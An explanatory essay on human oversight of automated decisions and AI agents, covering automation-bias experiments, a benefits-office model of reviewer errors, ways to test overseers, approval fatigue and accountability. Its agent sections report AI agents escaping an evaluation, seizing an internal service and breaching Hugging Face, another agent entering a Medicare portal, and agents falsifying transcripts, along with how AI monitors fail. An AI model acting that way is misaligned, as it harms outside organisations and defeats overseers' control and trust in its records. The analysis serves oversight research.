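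The loss from pairing was clearest on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). Pairs seemed to gain on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but there were only 34 such results and the gain could be due to chance. Granting or refusing a benefit is a choice from a fixed set, so the benefits office's decisions fall into the less promising group.

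The 2024 analysis predates current models, and most of the AI in it wasn't generative. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), it also found no overall effect in either direction when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023, which could have meant that the problem was disappearing. The 2026 update makes this less likely, but it has weaknesses too. Only 54 of its experiments measured the AI alone, and excluding the outliers among them shrinks the loss from −0.35 to −0.20. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, and the researchers describe their own checks, on 30 papers at each stage, as a sanity check rather than a formal test. The update included only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models are probably well behind the ones companies sell now.

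Results varied greatly between experiments in both analyses, so neither average predicts what will happen in a particular office. But if the 2024 pattern holds, people will contribute less to accuracy as AI surpasses them at more tasks.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three ways an overseer can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving synergy, where the pair outperforms either alone. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if she catches the one error in a thousand that would kill someone, because average accuracy gives that error the same weight as a trivial one.

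### Whether professionals correct discrimination

Legislators often want human oversight to stop a system from treating groups unfairly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether oversight does this in hiring and lending. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, which stood in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to repay, which stood in for creditworthiness.

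The researchers then trained AI systems to predict the results. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" ones ignored both characteristics. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times, either without AI or with grades from a fair or generic system. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

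The professionals followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic AI turned the preference for women into a preference for men.

Participants didn't follow either AI very often. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-rated one only about 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. Their full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows that the applicants people chose did worse than those the AI recommended. Applicants chosen by bankers with the generic AI repaid 110 points on average, while those it recommended repaid 120. In hiring, the chosen applicants completed 60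 sums and the recommended ones 65. People without AI did about as well as random selection would have, and access to AI didn't improve people's choices.

The professionals thus ignored most of what the AI got right, yet its bias still affected their decisions. Both can happen because a slight influence on each of several thousand choices is enough to change the overall balance between men and women, even though nobody would notice it in a single choice.

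The harm from ignoring the AI may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants it later graded. The task was also artificial, with six facts about each applicant and a few euros at stake. Still, the participants were experienced, and 55 percent often used decision software at work. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted guidance on when to override a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

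### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School describe a much stronger form of automation bias. They call it "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, as if it were one's own. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where the person still directs the reasoning.

Their three experiments used questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people answered seven such questions alone, while 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer a random selection of the questions correctly and give the tempting wrong answer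 to the rest.

People without the chatbot answered 45.8 percent of questions correctly. Those with access answered 71.0 percent correctly when the chatbot was right and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and in those cases rejected 20.2 percent of its wrong answers and 7.3 percent of its right ones. Access raised their confidence by almost 12 percentage points, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

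Many participants who followed the chatbot on the other 80 percent of wrong answers may have agreed with it rather than surrendered their judgment. The chatbot gave the answer that these questions tempt people to give, and people working alone were wrong more than half the time. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 percent, which is still large, is a better measure of the harm the chatbot did.

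In the second experiment, with 485 people, those given only 30 seconds per question did worse overall, but the time limit had no clear effect on how well they told good advice from bad. In the third, with 450 people, some participants were paid for correct answers and told after each question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong advice, while the others rejected 20.0 percent. They also rejected less of the correct advice, 7.8 percent compared with 12.4 percent.

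Wharton Executive Education (2026), which teaches managers, says the findings have significant implications for anyone who manages people. That may be right, but the participants were solving puzzles, and none had been hired to check the chatbot. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, who considered themselves better than AI at judging individual cases, resisted advice much more. People probably defer more when they doubt their own answer, though comparing two such different experiments can't establish that.

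### How a reviewer can add errors

A reviewer can correct a good share of a system's mistakes and still increase the total number. Suppose software at a benefits office decides 10,000 claims a month and gets 2 percent of them wrong, and a reviewer checks them all.

- The system wrongly decides 200 claims and correctly decides 9,800.
- The reviewer corrects 40 percent of the wrong decisions, which is 80, and leaves 120.
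- She also overturns 3 percent of the correct decisions, which is 294.
- The office ends up with 120 + 294 = 414 errors, more than twice as many as without her.

She does harm because correct decisions are so much more common than wrong ones. To break even, she could wrongly overturn only as many decisions as she corrects, which is 80 out of 9,800, or about 0.82 percent. In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions she corrects, and *w* the share of correct decisions she overturns, she reduces errors only if

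*w* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*).

Even a reviewer who caught all 200 errors would add more errors than they removed if they also overturned 3 percent of the correct decisions. As the system improves, the share of correct decisions a reviewer can overturn without doing net harm shrinks. If the system were wrong on only 0.2 percent of claims, a reviewer who corrected 40 percent of its errors would reduce the total only if they overturned fewer than one in a thousand correct decisions.

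Shaw and Nave found that people rejected 20.2 percent of wrong advice and 7.3 percent of right advice. Someone who does the same reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 27 percent of the time. With payment and feedback, that threshold falls to about 16 percent. These rates come from puzzles and won't carry over exactly to benefits claims, but few offices would knowingly buy a system that was wrong on one claim in six.

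Some errors are worse than others, but a simple count treats them all the same. If the 80 corrected decisions were all wrongful refusals, and the 294 new errors were all payments to ineligible people, the reviewer would have protected 80 people from losing money they live on. The office might reasonably keep her as a reviewer if it considered a wrongful refusal more than 3.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment. It should state that reason openly, because otherwise people will assume that she makes the decisions more accurate.

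She also needs time. If the office's five reviewers have a total of 600 hours a month for 10,000 claims, they can spend 3.6 minutes on each. At forty minutes per claim, they could properly assess only 900.

The office could do better by choosing which claims to review. Suppose it can identify 1,000 difficult claims that contain half of the errors. At the same rates as before, reviewers would correct 40 of the 100 wrong decisions and overturn 27 of the 900 correct ones, so total errors would fall from 200 to 187. Reviewers would also have 36 minutes per claim, which might improve both rates. This works only if the office knows where the system is likely to fail. Even then, nobody would catch the 100 errors in the other claims.

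### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms (Green, 2022). He argues that people can't perform the functions these policies assign to them, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look legitimate. An agency can point to the person who checks the algorithm instead of defending the algorithm itself. Oversight then gives the public a false sense of security, and vendors and agencies can avoid answering for the harm.

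Green wants to reverse the burden of proof in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. At the benefits office, the director would have to test how well her clerks oversee the software before buying it. The public would then review the agency's justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only if the public approved.

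In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) recommends using human monitors only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the given case. He cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues (2022) in which participants failed to identify and improve incorrect recommendations. TechDispatch (2025), a publication of the European Data Protection Supervisor, calls it a mistake to assume that systems combining humans and machines work better.

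Accuracy may not be the only reason to involve a person. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias. A claimant might want to explain her situation to someone who can understand it, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. That is a good reason to offer her a conversation, but it does little to justify having a clerk sign refusals without meeting anyone. An agency that involves people for this reason should still have to show that claimants get a real hearing, which it could test.

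Another objection is that Green compares oversight with an ideal. Offices have never had to prove that clerks working without software make good decisions, and in both analyses by Vaccaro and colleagues, people did better with AI than alone. If the law rules out full automation, a flawed combination of person and software may be the best option available, and a long approval process would delay an improvement. This objection seems fair for systems that replace poor human decisions. However, the average gain is weak evidence about a particular office, and a trial with a few hundred old claims would not delay the purchase by much.

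A supporter of oversight could also argue that the experiments mostly test bad oversight, in which untrained people see a recommendation and click. Better pay and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong advice. Green's proposal allows for this objection because an agency with a better design could show that it works, which is the most attractive feature of the proposal's first stage. It is less clear whether the public could judge the evidence in the second stage.

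### How to test an overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers succeed. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argues for such testing. In the benefits office, a test would have to establish how many wrong decisions each clerk corrects, how many correct ones she overturns, and whether the office makes fewer errors with her than without her.

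The overall rate of overrides doesn't show how well clerks catch mistaken flags. A clerk who rejects 3 percent of flags might be rejecting exactly the mistaken ones or picking them at random. The office therefore has to know which decisions were right. It can have two experienced assessors decide a random sample of claims from scratch, without seeing the score or each other's conclusion, and a third settle any disagreements.

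With a system that is wrong 2 percent of the time, a random sample of 500 claims would contain only about ten errors, too few to judge anyone by. The office can solve this by adding files with known wrong flags to the clerk's ordinary queue, without telling her which they are, and recording what she does. It should use old or fictional cases, so that no real claimant loses money if she accepts a wrong flag. The planted errors should also resemble ones the system has made, because a clerk who catches an obvious error, such as a birth year of 1850, may still miss a subtle one, such as an outdated address.

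Planted errors have to be rare. If half of the files are wrong, as in the Wharton experiments, a clerk who gets any feedback will soon learn to be suspicious, and the test will overstate how alert she is on an ordinary day. The test should also last long enough for her to get bored, because a test of a few minutes might miss lapses in attention that come later. The Parliament Magazine describes the death in 2018 of Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. The car had been driving itself for almost twenty minutes when it alerted its operator, 0.2 seconds before the collision.

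Measuring wrongful overrides takes many cases. Suppose a clerk overturns 8 of 1,000 decisions that the assessors had found correct. Her true rate could plausibly be from about 0.35 to 1.6 percent, so it might be well below or well above the break-even rate of 0.82 percent. The office could pool several clerks' results to learn whether its oversight works overall, but it would then know less about each clerk.

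To find out what the clerks add, the office should compare the system's decisions with those of clerks who saw its output and clerks who didn't, all on the same claims. If clerks who saw the output do worse than the system alone, their review is adding errors. If they do worse than clerks who didn't see it, the office would be better off without the software. The office should also break the results down by group, because the Joint Research Centre found discrimination only by looking at thousands of choices together.

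### What has improved results

Payment combined with immediate feedback has the clearest experimental support, since it helped people reject more wrong advice and accept more right advice. Shaw and Nave didn't test payment and feedback separately, so we don't know which mattered. Feedback is much easier to give for puzzles than for benefits claims. A clerk may not learn that a refusal was wrong until an appeal succeeds months later, and she never learns about wrong refusals that weren't appealed. Planted errors could also help here if the office showed her the results.

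Dividing the work between the person and the AI is promising. In most experiments, each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, some division of labour was associated with better results for the pair, even compared with the better of the two working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that these comparisons are exploratory and don't show what caused the difference. At the benefits office, the software might check dates and income against databases, while the clerk decides only questions that call for judgment, such as whether someone had a good reason for leaving a job.

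Explanations have had mixed results. In research from 2024, neither explaining the AI's output nor stating its confidence made a significant difference. In research from 2026, AI improved people's performance over working alone by more when its outputs came with explanations. That extra gain could come from people accepting more advice from an AI that was usually right, so it doesn't show that explanations help people reject wrong outputs. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, but this did not make them better at choosing.

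Changing the system worked better than warning people. Warning professionals that the generic AI might lead them to discriminate didn't make them follow it less than the fair one, but removing gender from the AI's inputs did reduce gender bias in their decisions. The fair systems were less accurate, though, at about 85 percent compared with 91 or 92 percent for the generic ones.

There is less evidence on training. Airlines teach pilots how automation works and how it can fail, and encourage them to fly by hand sometimes to keep up their skills. This has probably helped, but aviation has changed in so many other ways that we can't tell how much.

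More time doesn't guarantee better oversight, judging by the Wharton puzzles, but overseers can't check properly when they have far too little. In the workshops on AI grading by Faas and colleagues, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 students' answers, or about 15 seconds each. They found it more satisfying to learn where the AI tended to go wrong and look there, or to concentrate on borderline cases, than to check every answer. The workshops were meant to inform software design and didn't measure whether these strategies catch more errors. The benefits office could test that with a few dozen planted files.

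## Supervising AI agents

A clerk who catches the planted errors in her queue has shown she can judge individual decisions. Supervising an AI agent is harder, because she has to judge a process she didn't carry out.

Suppose the benefits office replaces its flagging system with an agent that collects a claimant's records, asks her former employer why she left, calculates what she is owed, drafts the decision, sends it and pays her. That might take 25 steps. If each step has an independent 99 percent chance of going right, about 22 percent of claims will contain at least one wrong step (1 − 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.22). Some wrong steps won't matter, and agents sometimes correct their own mistakes. But the draft that reaches the clerk looks just as tidy when a step has gone wrong. If at step four the agent opened the records of another woman with the same name, it may do every later calculation correctly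 and still wrongly refuse the claim. The clerk would have to go back to step four to find the mistake.

The office could ask her to approve every step instead. With sixty claims a day, she would get 1,500 requests, or one every 19 seconds for eight hours.

She could miss a problem even if she had time to read them all. As *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out, an action may not contain the information needed to judge it. The agent might have permission to read medical certificates, to save notes in a shared folder, and to send employers a link to that folder so they can confirm dates. Each step looks harmless, but together they send a woman's medical history to her former boss, and that disclosure can't be undone.

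### Approval fatigue

Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and Samir Passi of Data & Society argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers have designed oversight around the agent and neglected the person using it. The user wants to get a task done but is also supposed to guard against the agent's mistakes. In practice, she does this by answering the agent's requests for permission to continue. Her part in the work shrinks to giving consent, and after enough requests she stops paying close attention to what she is approving, a problem called approval fatigue.

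Mitchell and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". It builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. If developers train an agent using approvals as a sign that it did well, tired reviewers will teach it to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, which people will then approve even more readily. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and don't demonstrate it. The evidence that people lose skills is also mixed, as the colonoscopy studies show.

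There is better evidence that people approve things they shouldn't. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent sometimes tried to do more than its task called for. Participants who approved actions step by step allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3 percent. If an agent overreaches three times during a job and the overseer has the same chance of allowing it each time, at least one overreaching action gets through about 79 percent of the time.

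Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93 percent of its permission requests, according to the company's 2026 post on the product's automatic mode. Most of those requests may well deserve approval, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to stepping in when needed, which may be a sensible use of their attention if they notice the right moments to interrupt.

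Like Sterz and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues want users to form their own view before they see the machine's output. They would also have users write that view down. At high-stakes moments, the software could also ask users what assumption their approval rests on. The clerk might write "eligible, left because the firm closed", then open a draft that says the claimant resigned, and know at once what to check. Again, this would use up most of the time the agent saved, and the clerk could type the same sentence every time. The proposal therefore suits a few important decisions but would not work for 1,500 requests a day. For the rest, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch, so that people can judge related actions together. A clerk who saw the certificate, the folder and the link side by side would have a fair chance of spotting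 the leak.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that stopped asking after a tired clerk's hundred quick approvals would be treating fatigue as standing permission. The study also recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, when a clerk refuses to let the agent email an employer, it might next ask to phone instead.

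Writing the rules for an AI agent in advance, a form of anticipatory oversight, doesn't automatically prevent overreach. Among the first 94 participants in the permission experiment, those who wrote their own policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each step (95 percent confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 of the 94 wrote policies, so the size of the gap is uncertain. An organisation that tests the limits it sets for an agent before relying on them may do better than a person writing rules for an agent she has never used.

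### Singapore's framework

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched a governance framework for AI agents, which Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) calls the first in the world. Under the framework, organisations should limit in advance what an agent can access and do, have people approve critical or irreversible steps, monitor the agent throughout its use, and inform and train the people who work with it. The framework is voluntary, but according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

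The benefits office could apply it like this:

| Step | Who approves | What the office logs | How the office reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect records | Nobody for single claims. The director approves the list of databases and reviews it every month | Every search and the claim it was for | It can delete copies and withdraw access, but can't undo a disclosure |
| Draft the decision | Nobody | The records and rules behind the draft | A clerk discards the draft |
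| Send an award | Nobody, below a set amount. A clerk checks a random sample the next morning | The letter and the calculation | It sends a corrected letter, though the claimant may already have signed a lease |
| Send a refusal | A clerk who has read the file and written down her own view | Her view, the draft and any difference between them | It withdraws the refusal and pays what it owes |
| Pay | Nobody for ordinary payments, which go out after a day's delay. A second official approves large sums and new bank accounts | The amount, the account and who released the money | It cancels the payment during the delay. After that, it has to ask for the money back |

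The one-day delay makes an otherwise irreversible step reversible, but the claimant has to wait a day longer. It helps only if someone looks at the payments during that day, or if a claimant or bank can report a problem.

In this design, a clerk approves every refusal, while most awards go out without a clerk's approval, because a refusal can do harm that a later payment won't undo. A woman who couldn't pay her rent in March may have lost her flat by the time the money arrives in June. The office therefore has to consider whether it can undo the harm to the claimant as well as the entry in its own records.

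The agent also must not produce refusals faster than clerks can read them, or the office will be tempted to give clerks eight minutes per file again.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* accepts that people can't approve every action in a long chain, and recommends setting intervention points by risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It also says organisations can relax approval requirements once an agent has shown that it is reliable. Relaxing approval seems right for frequent steps whose results somebody checks. It is much riskier for rare steps, since a thousand correct ordinary payments reveal little about what the agent will do when a claimant has died. An agent's record of reliability should also start again when the vendor changes the model.

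### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's August technical report shows that its staff had several chances to intervene.

Around 26 May, a company team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a cybersecurity evaluation, and staff traced the activity to agents communicating through a shared internal service. The people on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service had failed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The responders took the service offline and made repairs. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know about the message board or grasp its significance, and evaluations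 resumed on 7 July.

The agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was affected. After another alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff worked out on 20 July that their own agents were probably responsible. They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face.

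People at OpenAI could have stopped a run two weeks before the attack. They had an alert and had correctly identified its source, but they let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as missing and failing to act on several warning signs. That is fair, though the signs were probably harder to interpret at the time, because signs of hacking are roughly what one expects from a hacking test. Stopping the run on 27 June also might not have prevented the attack. The company did take the compromised service offline on 5 July, but it resumed testing two days later without having understood the problem.

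This account of who knew what comes only from OpenAI. Researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI set the scope of their work, which did not include confirming the company's report. METR has since asked for outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

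METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. At ten seconds each, one person would need about eight days of nonstop reading to get through what the agents wrote in about five. The researchers also had about 1,300 extremely long records of the agents' reasoning and actions, and had to delegate much of the analysis to what they call "often-unreliable AI agents".

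OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment themselves. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. On 27 June, the run continued unless somebody argued for stopping it. The company is also working on ending evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page. These rules address the failure better than another alarm would, but they depend on people following them even when a pause would delay an important project.

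### The Medicare portal

The second case involved no ignored alert, because nobody seems to have noticed anything while it happened. An OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and texts released in parliament:

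| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What people knew | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |

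For the first 54 days, nobody could have stopped the agent or limited the damage, because nobody knew about it. For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew but hadn't told the agency, so the agency couldn't repair the weakness. OpenAI then emailed an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

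An organisation can thus be affected by an agent that someone else runs. It can't pause the agent and may not know that it exists, so its only protections are its own security and prompt notice from whoever runs the agent. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that this had allowed it to report another intrusion to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours (KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*). In November the Australian government accepted the recommendations of an urgent review, including one that would require companies to report such incidents. The announcement doesn't specify deadlines, penalties or what counts as a model acting out of control (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA*, 2026).

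### Using AI to monitor AI

No human team could read everything agents do on this scale, so some monitoring has to be automatic. OpenAI found the Medicare incident in a review of billions of agent runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models help search around 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. It had also notified more than 100 organisations, many of which might never have found out without such a search.

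OpenAI also uses AI monitors that read agents' reasoning and actions as they occur. It says that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that another of its reviewing models would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. These are the company's own claims about an incident whose details it already knew. Catching the next incident will be much harder, and a high detection rate is not enough by itself.

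Suppose a monitor watches 100,000 runs a day, ten of which are dangerous. It catches nine of them and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the harmless ones. Responders then get about 509 alerts a day, 500 of them false. At half an hour each, checking them takes about 255 hours, or 32 people working full time. If the company employs only six, they will learn that alerts are nearly always false and start dismissing them quickly. The responders would then have the same approval fatigue they are supposed to protect others from. Raising the alert threshold would reduce false alerts but also let more dangerous runs through.

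A monitor can also share the faults of the agent it monitors. If both use similar models, a flawed plan that looks reasonable to one may look reasonable to the other. Some monitors read an agent's stated reasoning, but Mitchell and colleagues note that this reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove the agent's actions. The records may be unreliable too. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI concludes that safeguards have to be independent of one another.

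People therefore still need to be able to check a few things without the monitor. They need a record of actions that the agent can't alter, to compare with the agent's summary. They should read a random sample of the runs the monitor passed, since its alerts don't show what it misses. They can plant known bad runs, as the benefits office does with its clerks, and see whether the monitor flags them. Someone also has to try the stop button on a running system from time to time and confirm that everything stops.

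The benefits office could do all of this on a small scale. A second AI system might compare each refusal with the claimant's file and mark contradictions, which would lead the clerk to step four much faster than reading on her own. But if the office then cut her time to eight minutes because the second system had already checked the file, it would still have no human overseer.

### When not to use an agent

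According to Mitchell and colleagues, people rarely ask whether effective oversight of a given system is possible. If it isn't, adding a person to the process won't help. An organisation should probably not let an agent take a step if nobody can judge it in the time available and a mistake could cause serious, irreversible harm. Tested limits can sometimes replace that judgment, as with the ship's defences against missiles, but only where the circumstances are predictable.

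People also make irreversible mistakes, and claimants can suffer while an office waits for better oversight. If clerks take ten weeks to pay and an agent takes two days, refusing to use the agent also does harm. This is a good reason not to ban the agent from the whole process, but a weaker reason to give it every power it could use. Most of the ten weeks may go on collecting records and calculating amounts, which the agent could do while a clerk still decides on refusals. The office could also withhold one power entirely, such as taking back overpayments from claimants' bank accounts. A wrong deduction can leave a family without food over a weekend, and the office loses little by having a person make each deduction.

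The office also has to decide beforehand what happens when it pauses the agent. OpenAI's 30-minute rule suits a test, where a pause mostly means losing time and money. On 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, one of several such pauses in 2026, and the public lost no service. The benefits office can't stop payments so easily, but it could suspend refusals at the first serious doubt and continue existing payments, provided it has staff to process new claims by hand.

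Declining to release a system isn't always enough. OpenAI never intended to release the model that drove the attack on Hugging Face, and the Medicare agent was also internal. Before running agents this capable where they could reach other people's systems, an organization has to decide whether people can supervise the agents.

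## Who decides and who answers

Some OpenAI staff now have both the power and the authority to end an experiment after a severe alert. But if they let a bad run continue and it damages another company, that company will demand an explanation, and perhaps compensation, from OpenAI's management.

Power, authority and answerability are separate parts of the working definition of responsible control, and different people can hold them. Someone may be able to stop a system without being entitled to decide about it, or be entitled to decide without having to answer for the result. In the benefits office, the three are spread out like this:

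| | Power | Authority | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | Can leave a refusal unsigned | Applies the rules to one claim | For each refusal she signs, to her supervisor |
| Director | Can suspend the system, at a high price | Decides whether and how the office uses it | For the office's results, to the ministry |
| Vendor | Can change what the system flags with an update | Decides what it sells | For the promises in its contract, to the office |
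| Ministry | Can order every office to use the system or drop it | Sets benefits policy | For the whole programme, to parliament |

The vendor's row is the most worrying. The vendor can change who gets refused by issuing an update, though nobody gave it authority over eligibility and claimants can't demand an explanation from it.

A rule that the same person must always hold all three would exclude some arrangements that work well, though it does explain what is wrong with the vendor's position and with making a clerk answer for refusals she had eight minutes to read. Judges, for example, have power and authority, but many democracies deliberately protect them from losing their jobs over an unpopular verdict. They answer by giving reasons and by having higher courts review their decisions. Some car factories let any worker stop the assembly line, although managers decide what the factory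 makes. A minister answers for thousands of decisions she never saw, which is fair as long as she could have changed how her officials made them. An auditor who also ran the system would be checking her own work.

These cases do not refute a weaker principle. Anyone with power over other people should answer to someone else for how they use it, and people should have to answer only for what they had a real chance to influence. The judge and the minister meet both requirements. The vendor has power over others without answering to anyone else for its use, and the clerk may have to answer for something she had no real chance to influence.

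### When nobody seems to be to blame

Some philosophers think AI will produce harms that nobody had a real chance to influence. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen it.
2. The behaviour of a learning system depends on what it has learned, which its makers didn't write and its operators can't predict.
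3. So for some of the harm such systems do, neither makers nor operators meet the condition.
4. The system can't be responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought this forced society to give up either such machines or its usual practice of holding people responsible. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, Khomkhunsorn (2025) sorts the replies into three camps. Some philosophers agree that nothing can close the gap. One of them, John Danaher, adds that people will still want to punish someone but will find nobody who deserves it. Others accept that the gap exists but would close it by assigning responsibility indirectly to designers and operators. A third camp denies that there is a gap.

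On blame, Khomkhunsorn joins the third camp. He thinks responsibility requires only partial or indirect control, not full and direct control. The benefits director can predict that the system will wrongly flag some claimants, even though she can't predict which ones. He also points out that some harm is nobody's fault. If an attentive driver within the speed limit kills a pedestrian who runs out in front of her, the death is terrible, but there is no culprit to find. He considers harm blameless if the person involved didn't intend it, wasn't negligent or reckless, and couldn't have prevented it.

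This seems right about the director. But accepting indirect control creates a problem, because many people have a little of it. Hundreds of engineers, data labellers and managers may have contributed to the vendor's model, and each can sincerely say that her part was small. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, write that when an AI agent goes wrong, "the failure is everyone's and no one's." They attribute this to causes spread over many people, agents that act faster than anyone can intervene, and laws written for human decisions made one after another.

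Medsker and Virmani also object to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without a prompt at each step, while philosophers in Kant's tradition use it for a being that can give itself moral laws. When an agent deletes a database, somebody has given it permission to delete databases, but a company that attributes the deletion to the agent's autonomous behaviour makes it sound as if the agent had decided like a person.

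Khomkhunsorn's most useful step is to separate three things that people mean by responsibility:

- **Culpability** means deserving blame for what happened.
- **Accountability** means treating the outcome as one's own and having to explain and justify it.
- **Active responsibility** looks forward. It means having a duty, because of one's role, to prevent harm and bring about a good result.

Suppose the benefits system refuses the woman who moved between shelters to escape her husband. The vendor may have tested its model as carefully as any vendor does, and the office may have checked it too, so possibly nobody deserves blame. Someone at the office still owes her an explanation, and someone should have had the job of looking for this kind of error beforehand. Khomkhunsorn thinks the gaps in accountability and active responsibility are real and more urgent than the gap in blame, partly because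 people who rely on automation can come to feel that its results have little to do with them. The researcher Mary Cummings called this effect a "moral buffer".

Compensation doesn't have to depend on blame either. The law often makes an employer pay for an employee's mistake even if the employer was careful, partly because the employer profits from the work and can spread the cost. The same rule could apply to an office that profits from using faster software. The European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their case, but Medsker and Virmani note that it has withdrawn the proposal.

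### The moral crumple zone

People sometimes close a responsibility gap too quickly by blaming whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person's position the "moral crumple zone". In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she wrote that a person in an automated system may become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the human inside, whereas blaming the person in an automated system protects the technology and the company behind it.

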